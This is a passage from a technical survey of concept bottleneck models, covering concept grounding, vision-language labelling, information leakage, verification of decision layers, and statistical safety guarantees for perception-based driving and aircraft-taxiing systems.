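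They then let an attacker change any pixel outside a concept's region and measured how far the concept's score moved on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Depth affected the change more than the number of parameters did. Adversarial training left the average between 0.6 and 0.9, and no training method gave both perfect accuracy and a small change. So networks can depend on irrelevant pixels even when there is no reason in the data to do so. But these attacks could produce images unlike any real one, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary use.

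A gentler test blacks out part of the image. Blacking out a concept's own region should change its score, and blacking out another concept's region should not. Raman and colleagues also applied this test to the bird photographs and to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which they used the presence of ten kinds of object as concepts:

| Images | Model | Change when its own region is black | Change when another region is black |
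|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The first number is hard to judge by itself. Only about a fifth of the attributes are present on a typical bird, and the model should still predict absent tail colours as absent when the tail is blacked out, so a perfectly local predictor might score about 0.2. Comparing the two numbers is more informative, and for birds they are almost equal. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour after the researchers covered the tail. They conclude that the model infers the colour from the head and body.

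A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Raman and colleagues suggest that this and similar designs may help, because they lowered the attack test score on the shapes from 1.0 to about 0.7. The blackout results for the same shapes don't support this, because the concept embedding model reacted nearly as much to the wrong regions as to the right one, while the standard model reacted almost only to the right one.

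A theorem in the paper explains why correlated concepts encourage this. Suppose the model already knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values are clues to another concept. Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images and is right with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when present. Then some predictor gets the other concept wrong at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

of the time without looking at it. With ten clues, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 8%. The second term requires the clues to occur independently, since ten copies of one clue are no better than one. More varied training data weaken such clues. In the experiments, models that saw more combinations of concepts gave more consistent scores to images with the same true value.

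Using context isn't always a fault. A driver who sees cross traffic moving can infer that the light is red, and engineers need $g$ to report every red light, whichever part of the image it uses. But a predictor that relies on context can pass a test on ordinary photographs and fail when the context changes, so its measured error rate is weaker evidence of how it will perform in new places.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

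Expert labels for 112 attributes of every bird are expensive, so many developers let a vision-language model produce them. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with human ones. They used three models. CLIP scores how well an image matches a description, Grounding DINO finds the objects that a text describes, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. The table gives precision, the share of reported concepts that were really there, followed by recall, the share of present concepts that the model reported, both averaged over the concepts:

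| Labelling model | Synthetic 3D shapes (42 concepts) | Celebrity faces (39 concepts) | Birds (112 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results were for the simplest images, coloured shapes in an empty room. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such synthetic images in training. They chose labelling models that developers of bottleneck models use, and expected larger ones to do better but cost more. The figures therefore describe the labels used in published bottleneck models rather than the best labels a machine could produce now.

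The follow-up study *Concepts Worth Having* shows how such labels affect the finished models and proposes a remedy. Its method keeps a vision-language model's embeddings but takes the concept labels from experts, who annotate 340 images. For each concept, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for a new image from annotated images with similar embeddings and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. The method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts the experts should label next.

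The table compares this method with bottleneck models that learned from experts or from machines. The first figure in each cell is the chance that the model scores a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The second is the F1 score of the final output:

| Source of the concept labels | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all training images | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.69 |
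| CLIP | 0.72 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.99 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.60 |
| Experts, 340 images, with CLIP embeddings | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.80 |

On the faces, the models with machine-made labels predicted the person's gender better than the model with expert labels did, but their concepts were much worse. An engineer who looked only at the gender predictions would choose the model with CLIP labels, which scores 0.68 on its concepts, over the one with expert labels, which scores 0.93. Debole and colleagues had already found this pattern, and they trace part of it to leakage, which means the concept values carry information that their names don't cover. Their own concept scores for these models are far lower, such as 0.25 for CLIP labels on birds. They describe their measure in the same way, but the two sets of figures can't be on the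 same scale.

The 340 images were between 0.7% and 7% of the training data, and they closed much of the gap. On a set of skin photographs, the new method's concepts had an F1 score of 0.67, about as good as those of a bottleneck model with full expert labels, while all three methods with machine-made labels scored 0.42. Its predicted probabilities were also closer to the observed frequencies, with an error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the models with machine-made labels. Accurate probabilities are useful for safety, since a car could slow down when it is unsure that there is no red light.

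The method makes labels easier to obtain but makes $g$ harder to certify, because the concept predictor now includes the image encoder of CLIP or a similar model. That encoder is far larger than the small transformers in the verification competition.

### What "verifiable" means in a region-based bottleneck

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tie each concept to a place in the image so that a person can check it. They train an image generator on medical images, together with an encoder that converts an image into the generator's internal code. Linear layers compute the concepts from this code. To show where a concept lies, the system works in four steps:

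1. It encodes the image and redraws it from the code.
2. It shifts the code by various amounts in the direction that strengthens or weakens the concept, and redraws the image each time.
3. For each redrawn image, it marks the 5% of pixels that changed most, ignoring very small changes.
4. It keeps the pixels that it marked in at least five of the images.

A doctor can then see whether the predicted concept "streaks" corresponds to the streaks in a skin lesion or to a hair beside them. The paper uses "verifiable" to mean that people can inspect the result. It contains no formal proof and no property that a verifier could check.

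The evidence for the maps is also limited. Fang and colleagues show example images in which their maps look sharper than those of other methods. They report no localisation score, although their skin dataset includes expert markings of where the concepts lie. Their model predicted concepts about as well as the best competing models, with an average F1 score of 63% on skin images and 39% on chest x-rays.

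The x-ray task shows why inspection is useful. Its rule labels an image "abnormal" if any of 14 findings is present, which is the same form as the braking rule but with more concepts. All but one of the 16,384 concept vectors lead to "abnormal", so the final label gives almost no information about which finding the model predicted. A map could reveal that two concepts are swapped, which no proof about the rule can detect. If the driving model had swapped "red light" and "pedestrian", strengthening "red light" would change the picture of a pedestrian, and a person would notice.

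Inspection covers only the images someone looks at. The map shows where the generator draws the concept, which may differ from the pixels that influenced the encoder, so changes elsewhere in the original image could still alter the code.

Engineers could state part of the requirement formally. For a photograph $x$ with a red light inside a box $B$, they could require

$$|g_{\text{red}}(x') - g_{\text{red}}(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every image } x' \text{ that matches } x \text{ inside } B.$$

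This property involves only pixels, so a verifier can work with it directly. The attack that Raman and colleagues ran on the synthetic shapes was in effect a search for counterexamples to such a property, and it found large changes in every network's concept scores. A predictor that receives only the pixels inside $B$ has the property automatically. In both cases someone still has to draw the box around the right object, and a predictor that mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light can still satisfy the property.

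## Information that reaches the decision outside the concepts

A well-grounded concept score can still carry information beyond the concept it is named for. For example, a "red light" score can be above 0.5 exactly when there is a red light, while its precise value also depends on other things in the scene. This extra information is called leakage, and the decision layer $f$ can use it.

### Two forms of leakage

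Take a simplified driving model in which red lights and pedestrians each appear in half of all frames, independently of each other, and the car should brake for either. Suppose the concept predictor $g$ gives "red light" these scores:

| In the frame | Share of frames | "Red light" score | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0.1 | Go |
| Pedestrian only | 1/4 | 0.4 | Brake |
| Red light, with or without a pedestrian | 1/2 | 0.9 | Brake |

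Thresholding the red-light score at 0.5 correctly classifies the light in every frame. But a decision layer that brakes whenever this score exceeds 0.25 also makes the right decision every time, without using the "pedestrian" concept.

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how many bits of uncertainty about $B$ disappear once $A$ is known. The uncertainty about the correct action is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a red light removes 0.31 of them, but knowing the score removes all 0.81. This excess is *concepts-task leakage*:

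$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat C_i$ the predicted one and $Y$ the final label. *Interconcept leakage* is the same excess for another concept, $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. Here, the true presence of a red light gives no information about pedestrians, but the score gives 0.5 bits.

### Soft values and joint training

Soft values leak information even if $g$ never learns about the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images contained no 4s or 5s, so both true concepts were always 0 and allowed only 50% accuracy. They used sequential training, which freezes $g$ before fitting $f$, and the model still reached 69%. The predicted probability that a digit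 is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits, so it preserves some of the differences among the other digits.

Joint training adds a reward for leaking. In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

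Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, tested several causes of leakage separately. Leakage fell as they increased $\lambda$, the weight on the concept labels, but it levelled off above zero. When $\lambda$ was above about 10, the models often learned the task badly. Raw scores leaked more than probabilities. When they removed concepts that the task needed, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear $f$ had to learn a task that isn't a linear function of the concepts.

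This last cause is awkward for verification, because a linear layer is the easiest kind of $f$ to prove things about. Debot and Marra give a simple case, a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear layer can compute this label from the two concepts alone. A linear layer can compute it if another input encodes "the first but not the second", so training favours a model that passes this information to the layer.

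### Embeddings, bypasses and linear concept layers

Some designs deliberately open a wider channel. A concept embedding model predicts two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. The concept labels constrain only the probability, but $f$ uses the vectors, which can carry almost any information. Parisini and colleagues found that putting more weight on the concept labels increased the information each vector carried about other concepts. They also cite an earlier result on bird photographs, where these models kept essentially the same task accuracy after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

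Other models give $f$ extra unnamed values alongside the concepts. This bypass, like the rule selector in CMR, lets information reach the decision without passing through the concepts. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) kept nearly the same accuracy with up to 55% of its concepts missing, because the bypass made up for them.

A model can also have a bypass that nobody intended. Many recent models start from an existing image network, multiply its embedding $e$ by a matrix $W_c$ to get concept scores, and multiply those by a matrix $W_f$ to get class scores. The result is

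$$W_f\,(W_c\, e) = (W_f W_c)\, e,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. If the list of concepts is long enough, training can choose $W_f$ to imitate almost any such classifier, whatever the concepts are. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrated this by using random strings of letters as concepts. The model still classified more than 85% of images correctly among 100 classes, and it did equally well with vocabulary from Roman law.

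Tapli and colleagues recommend putting a non-linear step inside the concept predictor. With that step, accuracy with irrelevant concepts fell by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts began to matter. But accuracy was still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so most of the performance came from information that the concept names don't describe.

### How far hard concepts close the channel

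Hard concept models pass on only 0 or 1 for each concept, which erases the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.4. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about a yes-or-no label. Soft models, which pass on the scores themselves, still reached high accuracy, while hard models fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

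On richer tasks, accuracy can drop sharply when a model passes on hard concepts instead of soft ones. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) used images of a robot arm holding an object. The label was the object's shape, which the listed concepts did not determine. A soft bottleneck model identified 99.9% of the shapes, while two designs that pass on hard concepts identified about 24%. Nearly all of the soft model's accuracy above that level came from leakage.

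Hard concepts don't completely prevent leakage. A list of 112 yes-or-no values can carry up to 112 bits, and naming one of 200 bird species takes fewer than 8. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. The predictor's mistakes can also carry information. If $g$ wrongly reports a stop sign whenever there is a pedestrian, a decision layer trained on those reports can learn to brake for pedestrians by using the false stop-sign reports. Training $f$ on the true concepts prevents it from learning such a code, but loses any accuracy that the code provided.

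### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the team replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with $\lambda = 0.1$ still predicted every label correctly, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 points because its $f$ depended on details of the predicted scores that the true values don't have.

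Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label. In the driving example it is $0.5/0.81 \approx 0.62$ for "red light". A second score, ICL, compares pairs of predicted concepts with pairs of true ones. Both were close to zero for hard models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost when true concepts replace predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

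Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead estimate

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

the information about the label that the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows the true ones. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets, and compare the uncertainty that remains. To test the method, they generated artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage. The estimates mostly fell as the leakage did, though this depended on the classifier. Random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for the true quantity, while a boosted-tree method called XGBoost was the most reliable. Apart from a small trial with a trained bottleneck model, also on artificial data, they have not tested the measure on real models.

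The two measures can disagree. In the driving example, the true values of "red light" and "pedestrian" together determine the action, so the predicted concepts add no information about it and the measure by Makonnen and colleagues gives 0. The CTL score for "red light" is still 0.62. A score of 0 on a complete concept list therefore doesn't prove that $f$ uses each concept for what its name describes. If the developers drop "pedestrian" from the list, the measure by Makonnen and colleagues rises to 0.5 bits.

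Neither measure detects a bypass, because both examine only the concept values. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model, which scores how well labels and concepts fit an image. The energy-based model has the best CTL because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

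### Why training does not produce a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each internal value to contain enough information to predict its concept but does nothing to remove other information. A value that encoded the entire image would satisfy this requirement.

To test this, they held some attributes back from the concept list. They then measured how much the model's internal values reveal about those attributes beyond what the listed concepts reveal, as a share of the total uncertainty about the attributes. The first figure in each cell is that share, and the second is the accuracy on the final task:

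| Model | Robot arm | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% / 100% | 19.8% / 72.1% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% / 100% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strongest setting | 0.0% / 24.9% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

The ordinary bottleneck model kept almost as much of the held-back information as a network without concepts. It even kept information irrelevant to the task, such as the object's vertical position in the robot images.

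The last row shows their remedy, a penalty that pulls a concept's internal value towards 3 for every image where the concept is present and towards −3 where it is absent. This shrinks the differences within each group and the information they can carry. The penalty worked completely on the robot images. On the small photographs, it removed only about a twentieth of the extra information that the ordinary bottleneck model kept. The bird figures vary by about a percentage point between runs, so the differences among them are weak evidence.

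### The case for letting information through

The opposing argument is based on these accuracy figures. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" can either use information outside its concepts or be wrong much of the time. Few people will use the inaccurate model, so the sensible aim is to control leakage.

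Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the extra values to contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts. *Localisation* requires the information about each concept to be in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, he adds a training term that penalises wrong labels when all predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones and the extra values are kept.

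He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had 500 unnamed extra values and the new training term, while the other had no extra channel and an $f$ trained on the true concepts:

| | With extra values | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model also gained more from corrections. To test whether it reasons the same way as the model without leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' linear decision layers. On average 4.31 of the five matched, about as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage (4.45). Without the new training term, only 2.01 matched.

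The comparison of weights offers limited reassurance because it includes the 500 extra values only when they are in the top five, and many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures imply that the leaky model is right and the other wrong on at least a quarter of the images. The leaky model's concepts are unlikely to explain those answers, since both models predict concepts about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the label in any model. He also concedes that some leaky models barely respond to corrections without the new term, and doesn't dispute that leakage can make models fail when conditions change.

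### When a correct correction makes things worse

Leakage does the most direct damage when a person corrects a concept. Suppose the driving model brakes when the "red light" score exceeds 0.25. With only a pedestrian ahead, the score is 0.4 and the car brakes. A supervisor sees that there is no red light and correctly sets the score to 0, so the car drives on towards the pedestrian.

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases the information about spread.

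A bypass avoids this erasure because the correction leaves the extra values unchanged, but it creates another problem. Suppose the label is "red light", and $g$ misreports the light in a share $p$ of frames. An extra value $z$ is 1 exactly when the report is wrong, and $f$ brakes when exactly one of the report and $z$ is 1. The model is always right, because $z$ cancels every mistake. If a person corrects a wrong report, $z$ stays at 1 and cancels the correction, so the decision changes from right to wrong. This model meets the sufficiency and localisation conditions exactly.

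*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves more generally that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already warned in an earlier paper that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on $f$.

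His training term covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but people usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues trained models to identify bird species using 80 lists of 50 concepts, and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. With the term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average error measure slightly, by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A further training term, which penalises any single correction that raises the error, cut that share to 51.4% and reduced the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases are small, and they are averages over many images, so they don't show how often a correction spoils an individual decision.

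### What leakage does to a proof

A proof about $f$ that covers every possible score still holds when there is leakage. But a proof that the car brakes whenever the "red light" score is above 0.5 doesn't establish that it brakes only for the named reasons. In the example, it also brakes at 0.4, when the log shows no red light and an investigator can't find a cause for the stop.

An incomplete concept list makes this leakage harder to detect. If the list includes "pedestrian", engineers can use a verifier to check whether the car brakes at every vector where that concept is 1. The check fails because the leaky layer doesn't use "pedestrian", and the car goes when "red light" is 0. Without that concept, engineers can't specify the check, even though the car's behaviour around pedestrians depends on the score for another concept.

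Leakage also makes certificates for the concepts less useful. A certificate that the "red light" score stays below 0.5 under small pixel changes still allows the score to move from 0.4 to 0.2. The red light is reported as absent in both cases, but the leaky layer's decision changes from "brake" to "go".

Engineers can test $f$ for this weakness directly. They can ask a verifier to prove that

$$f(c) = f(\text{round}(c)) \quad \text{for every } c \in [0,1]^k,$$

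where $\text{round}$ turns each score into 0 or 1 at the threshold. If the property holds, differences on the same side of the threshold can't affect the decision. The rule "brake when any score reaches 0.5" has the property. A linear layer with a yes-or-no output never has it if the decision depends on two or more hard concepts, because its boundary is a single flat surface and can't follow the corners between the rounded regions. Such a layer needs thresholded inputs, with the loss of accuracy that they can bring.

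A proof about a model with a bypass has to cover every value the bypass can take. If the bypass can add an unlimited amount to the score for "brake", it can override any concept, and no useful property holds. Developers can limit its contribution to between $-B$ and $B$. The bypass then cannot change any decision that the concepts alone make by a margin greater than $B$, and engineers can prove which concept vectors have that margin. Reducing $B$ lets the proof cover more decisions, but it also limits how much the bypass can compensate for missing concepts.

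Without such a limit, engineers can still measure how often the bypass changes the output. Debot and Marra's test gives the share of outputs that stay the same when the bypass is removed, and a standard statistical bound extends the result to new images of the same kind. If 60% of 1,000 test outputs stay the same, the true share lies between about 56% and 64% with 95% confidence. For the other outputs, the concepts alone would have given a different answer.

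## What can be claimed about the whole system

Developers can make several true claims about how the driving model treats red lights. The easiest claims to prove are the least useful to passengers. For the version with hard concepts, the claims run from the best proved to the most useful:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Whenever the concept predictor $g$ reports a red light, the model brakes. | A proof about the decision layer $f$ |
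| Whenever there is a red light and $g$ reports it, the model brakes. | The same proof |
| The model still brakes if someone slightly alters any photograph on a given list. | A certificate for each photograph, covering $g$ and $f$ together |
| On journeys of a stated kind, the model fails to brake at red lights no more often than $g$ misses them. | The same proof, plus a test of $g$ on random images from such journeys |

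### From a proof to a failure rate

A program can prove the claim about reported red lights by checking four concept vectors. The claim about real red lights that $g$ reports follows at once, because it covers a subset of the same cases. It also means that if the model drives through a red light, $g$ must have missed the light. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{no braking} \mid \text{red light}) \;\le\; \Pr(g \text{ misses it} \mid \text{red light}).$$

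Only testing can give a number for the right side of the inequality. Suppose the developers pick 3,000 red-light images at random from the journeys they care about, and $g$ misses none of them. If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the probability of no misses would be $0.999^{3000} \approx 5\%$, and it would be lower still for a higher rate. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the inequality gives the same limit for failures to brake. For $n$ images without a miss, the limit is about $3/n$, so a limit of one in a million would require about three million images. One miss among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

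A limit of 0.1% isn't very reassuring. A car that meets ten red lights a day, and classifies each from one image, could miss one every 100 days and still be within the limit.

The calculation also requires independent images. If the 3,000 images are video frames from 30 journeys, and $g$ tends to get all the frames of a journey right or all of them wrong, the test provides only about 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 9.5%. Developers can't retrain $g$ on the images it missed and then test it on the same set, because the images would no longer be a fresh sample. The test must use the same threshold as $f$, or the inequality can fail.

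Developers can get a limit that is never higher by counting how often the whole model fails to brake on the same images, but they would have to repeat the count for every new rule.

### Why a claim should depend on few concepts

Suppose a model has 112 concepts, as in the bird experiments, and gets each of them right on 97% of images. If the errors are independent, it gets all 112 right on $0.97^{112} \approx 3\%$ of images, and any given three right on about 91%. If the errors tend to fall on the same images, the figure for all 112 would be higher, but the individual accuracies don't show by how much. A claim that relies on every concept therefore needs a test of all of them together.

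The braking claim relies on one concept, while the rule "if the road is clear, go" relies on three. The model breaks the "go" rule when $g$ wrongly detects any hazard on a clear road, so the failure rate is at most the sum of the three false-alarm rates. If each rate is 1%, the failure rate is at most 3%, whether or not the errors occur together.

### Deriving an assumption without analysing the network

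A rate per image still isn't a claim about a journey, because a vehicle acts on one prediction after another. For their taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues worked out which sequences of estimates keep the plane safe:

1. They modelled the controller and the plane's movement as a machine with a finite number of states, and let the network's estimates take any value.
2. They added an error state for leaving the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turning more than 35 degrees.
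3. They worked backwards from the error state to find the estimates that lead to it.
4. They removed those estimates. The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption.

The resulting assumption about the estimates is small. With the coarsest division of the taxiway, it has 7 states, while the model of the controller and the plane has 99. With the finest division tested, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

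The seven-state assumption also serves as the run-time monitor. It does not need the plane's true position because, in the model, each command moves the plane in exactly one way, so the starting point and the commands so far determine where the plane is. For example, after a left turn from the centre, the plane is near the left edge and pointing left, so the monitor accepts only the three estimates that make the controller turn right. The seven states match the seven safe positions the plane can reach.

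This is also the guarantee's weakness. A gust of wind or a worn tyre can put a real plane somewhere the commands don't predict, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

The frequent alarms on long journeys come from the network's mistakes. On 11,108 images, one version of the network placed the plane correctly 96% of the time when it was near the centre line, but only 60% of the time when it was well to the right. An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects trouble.

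A monitor of this kind would be less useful for the driving model. The report (0, 0, 0) is correct on a clear road and dangerous at a red light, and the predictions alone don't show which situation the car is in. A monitor could flag a red light that disappears from the predictions for a single frame, but not one that $g$ never reported.

### Error rates for each set of conditions

Developers can also estimate how often a whole journey goes wrong. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, begin by observing that an average error rate can hide large differences between conditions. The taxiing network estimated the plane's heading correctly on 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones.

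They therefore counted the network's errors separately for each lighting condition and each true position of the plane. They replaced the camera and the network with these frequencies, and combined them with a model of the controller and the plane. The result is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. From it they calculated the probability of an error, such as straying too far from the centre line, within two stretches of 20 steps each. The plane started on the centre line and pointing straight ahead with a probability of at least 90%:

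| Lighting | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One average for all images | 30.7% |

The average is about ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for a dark one.

The second case was a simulated F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser distance measurements instead of a camera. An error meant hitting the edge of the track or taking too long. From a good starting position, the highest probability of an error was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. Starting on the right-hand side raised the highest probability for left turns to 80.4%. On straight track, the probability of an error was zero. A developer could conclude that the car is fit for some clockwise circuits but needs to handle left turns better.

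For journeys of unknown length, Watson and colleagues prove a simple rule. Suppose that each stretch has an error probability of at most $\epsilon$ from any acceptable starting point, and that the starting point for the next stretch is acceptable whenever no error has occurred. Then the probability of an error over $k$ stretches is at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^k.$$

For bright stretches with $\epsilon = 1\%$, this is 9.6% over ten stretches and 63% over a hundred. For stretches that may be bright or dark in any order, the smallest reported $\epsilon$ is about 31%, which gives 52% over two stretches.

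These calculations treat the measured frequencies as exact and assume that the errors depend only on the lighting and the plane's approximate position. But a network that misreads a patch of worn paint will probably misread it in every frame until the plane has passed it, so dangerous runs of errors could be more common than in the model. The team warns against taking the probabilities literally, because the models are highly simplified.

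### Limits on the size of an error

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a limit on the next one, without assuming anything about how the network works. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error on each of 99 journeys and sort them from smallest to largest. If the next journey is of the same kind, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The probability that it is no bigger than the 95th recorded error is therefore at least 95%.

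*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits to prove safety over whole journeys. A single limit would be too loose, because a camera that blurs at high speed may be accurate at low speed. The method divides the vehicle's possible states into regions, calculates a limit for each, and shares the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. A verification tool then computes every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within these limits at every step. If none of those states is unsafe, the journey is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

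They tested this on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car. In both cases, limits that vary by region gave significantly smaller computed sets than limits that vary over time. However, using more regions requires more data. If ten regions share the 5% equally, each needs at least 199 recorded journeys to have a finite limit.

The method suits quantities such as distance. Limiting the size of the error does not help with categories, because missing a red light, for example, is already the largest possible error, 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For categories, conformal prediction can instead provide a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a stated probability.

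*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the taxiing aircraft. Its shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. In the driving model, if the set contains both (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the only permitted action is "brake". In the paper's tests, the shield reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with one that trusted a single estimate. Sometimes no action is safe for every position, and the system has to stop or hand over to a person.

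The guarantee requires the images used to calculate the sets to be like those the plane will encounter. But restricting the plane's actions changes where it goes, and so changes the images. Geng and colleagues deal with this by recording journeys under the same controller that they verify. Developers who replace the decision layer of a driving model face the same problem. A car that brakes earlier sees traffic lights from further away, so the miss rate the developers measured with the old rule may no longer apply.

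### Declining to answer and asking a person

A model can also be more reliable if it answers only when it is confident. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, built this into concept bottleneck models with yes-or-no outputs. Their model calculates the probability of "yes" by averaging the output of $f$ over every combination of concepts, weighted by the probability of each combination. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$, and the model declines to answer if the probability of "yes" lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

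If the probabilities are *calibrated*, the model is right on at least a fraction $1-\tau$ of the images it answers. Calibrated means, for example, that the answer is "yes" for 90% of the images with a stated probability of 90%. The calculation also assumes that the concepts are independent once the image is known, and that they contain everything the image reveals about the answer, which is false if the concept list is incomplete.

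When the model declines, a person can check some of the concepts. The method prioritises a concept if its value is uncertain and matters to the answer:

$$\text{gain}_k = q_k(1-q_k)\,\big(f(q \text{ with } q_k = 1) - f(q \text{ with } q_k = 0)\big)^2,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of concept $k$. Suppose the driving model gives "red light" 30%, "car in front" 2% and "pedestrian" 1%. The probability that the car should brake is 32%, so with $\tau = 5\%$ the model declines. The gains are about 0.198, 0.009 and 0.005, so the person should check the light. If there is no red light, the probability falls to 3% and the model answers "go".

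The table gives the share of images that the models answered with $\tau = 5\%$:

| Task | Concepts | Network without concepts | Safeguard alone | Safeguard with a 20% checking budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 112 | 86.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Flycatchers | 112 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| Melanoma | 17 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 52.9% |
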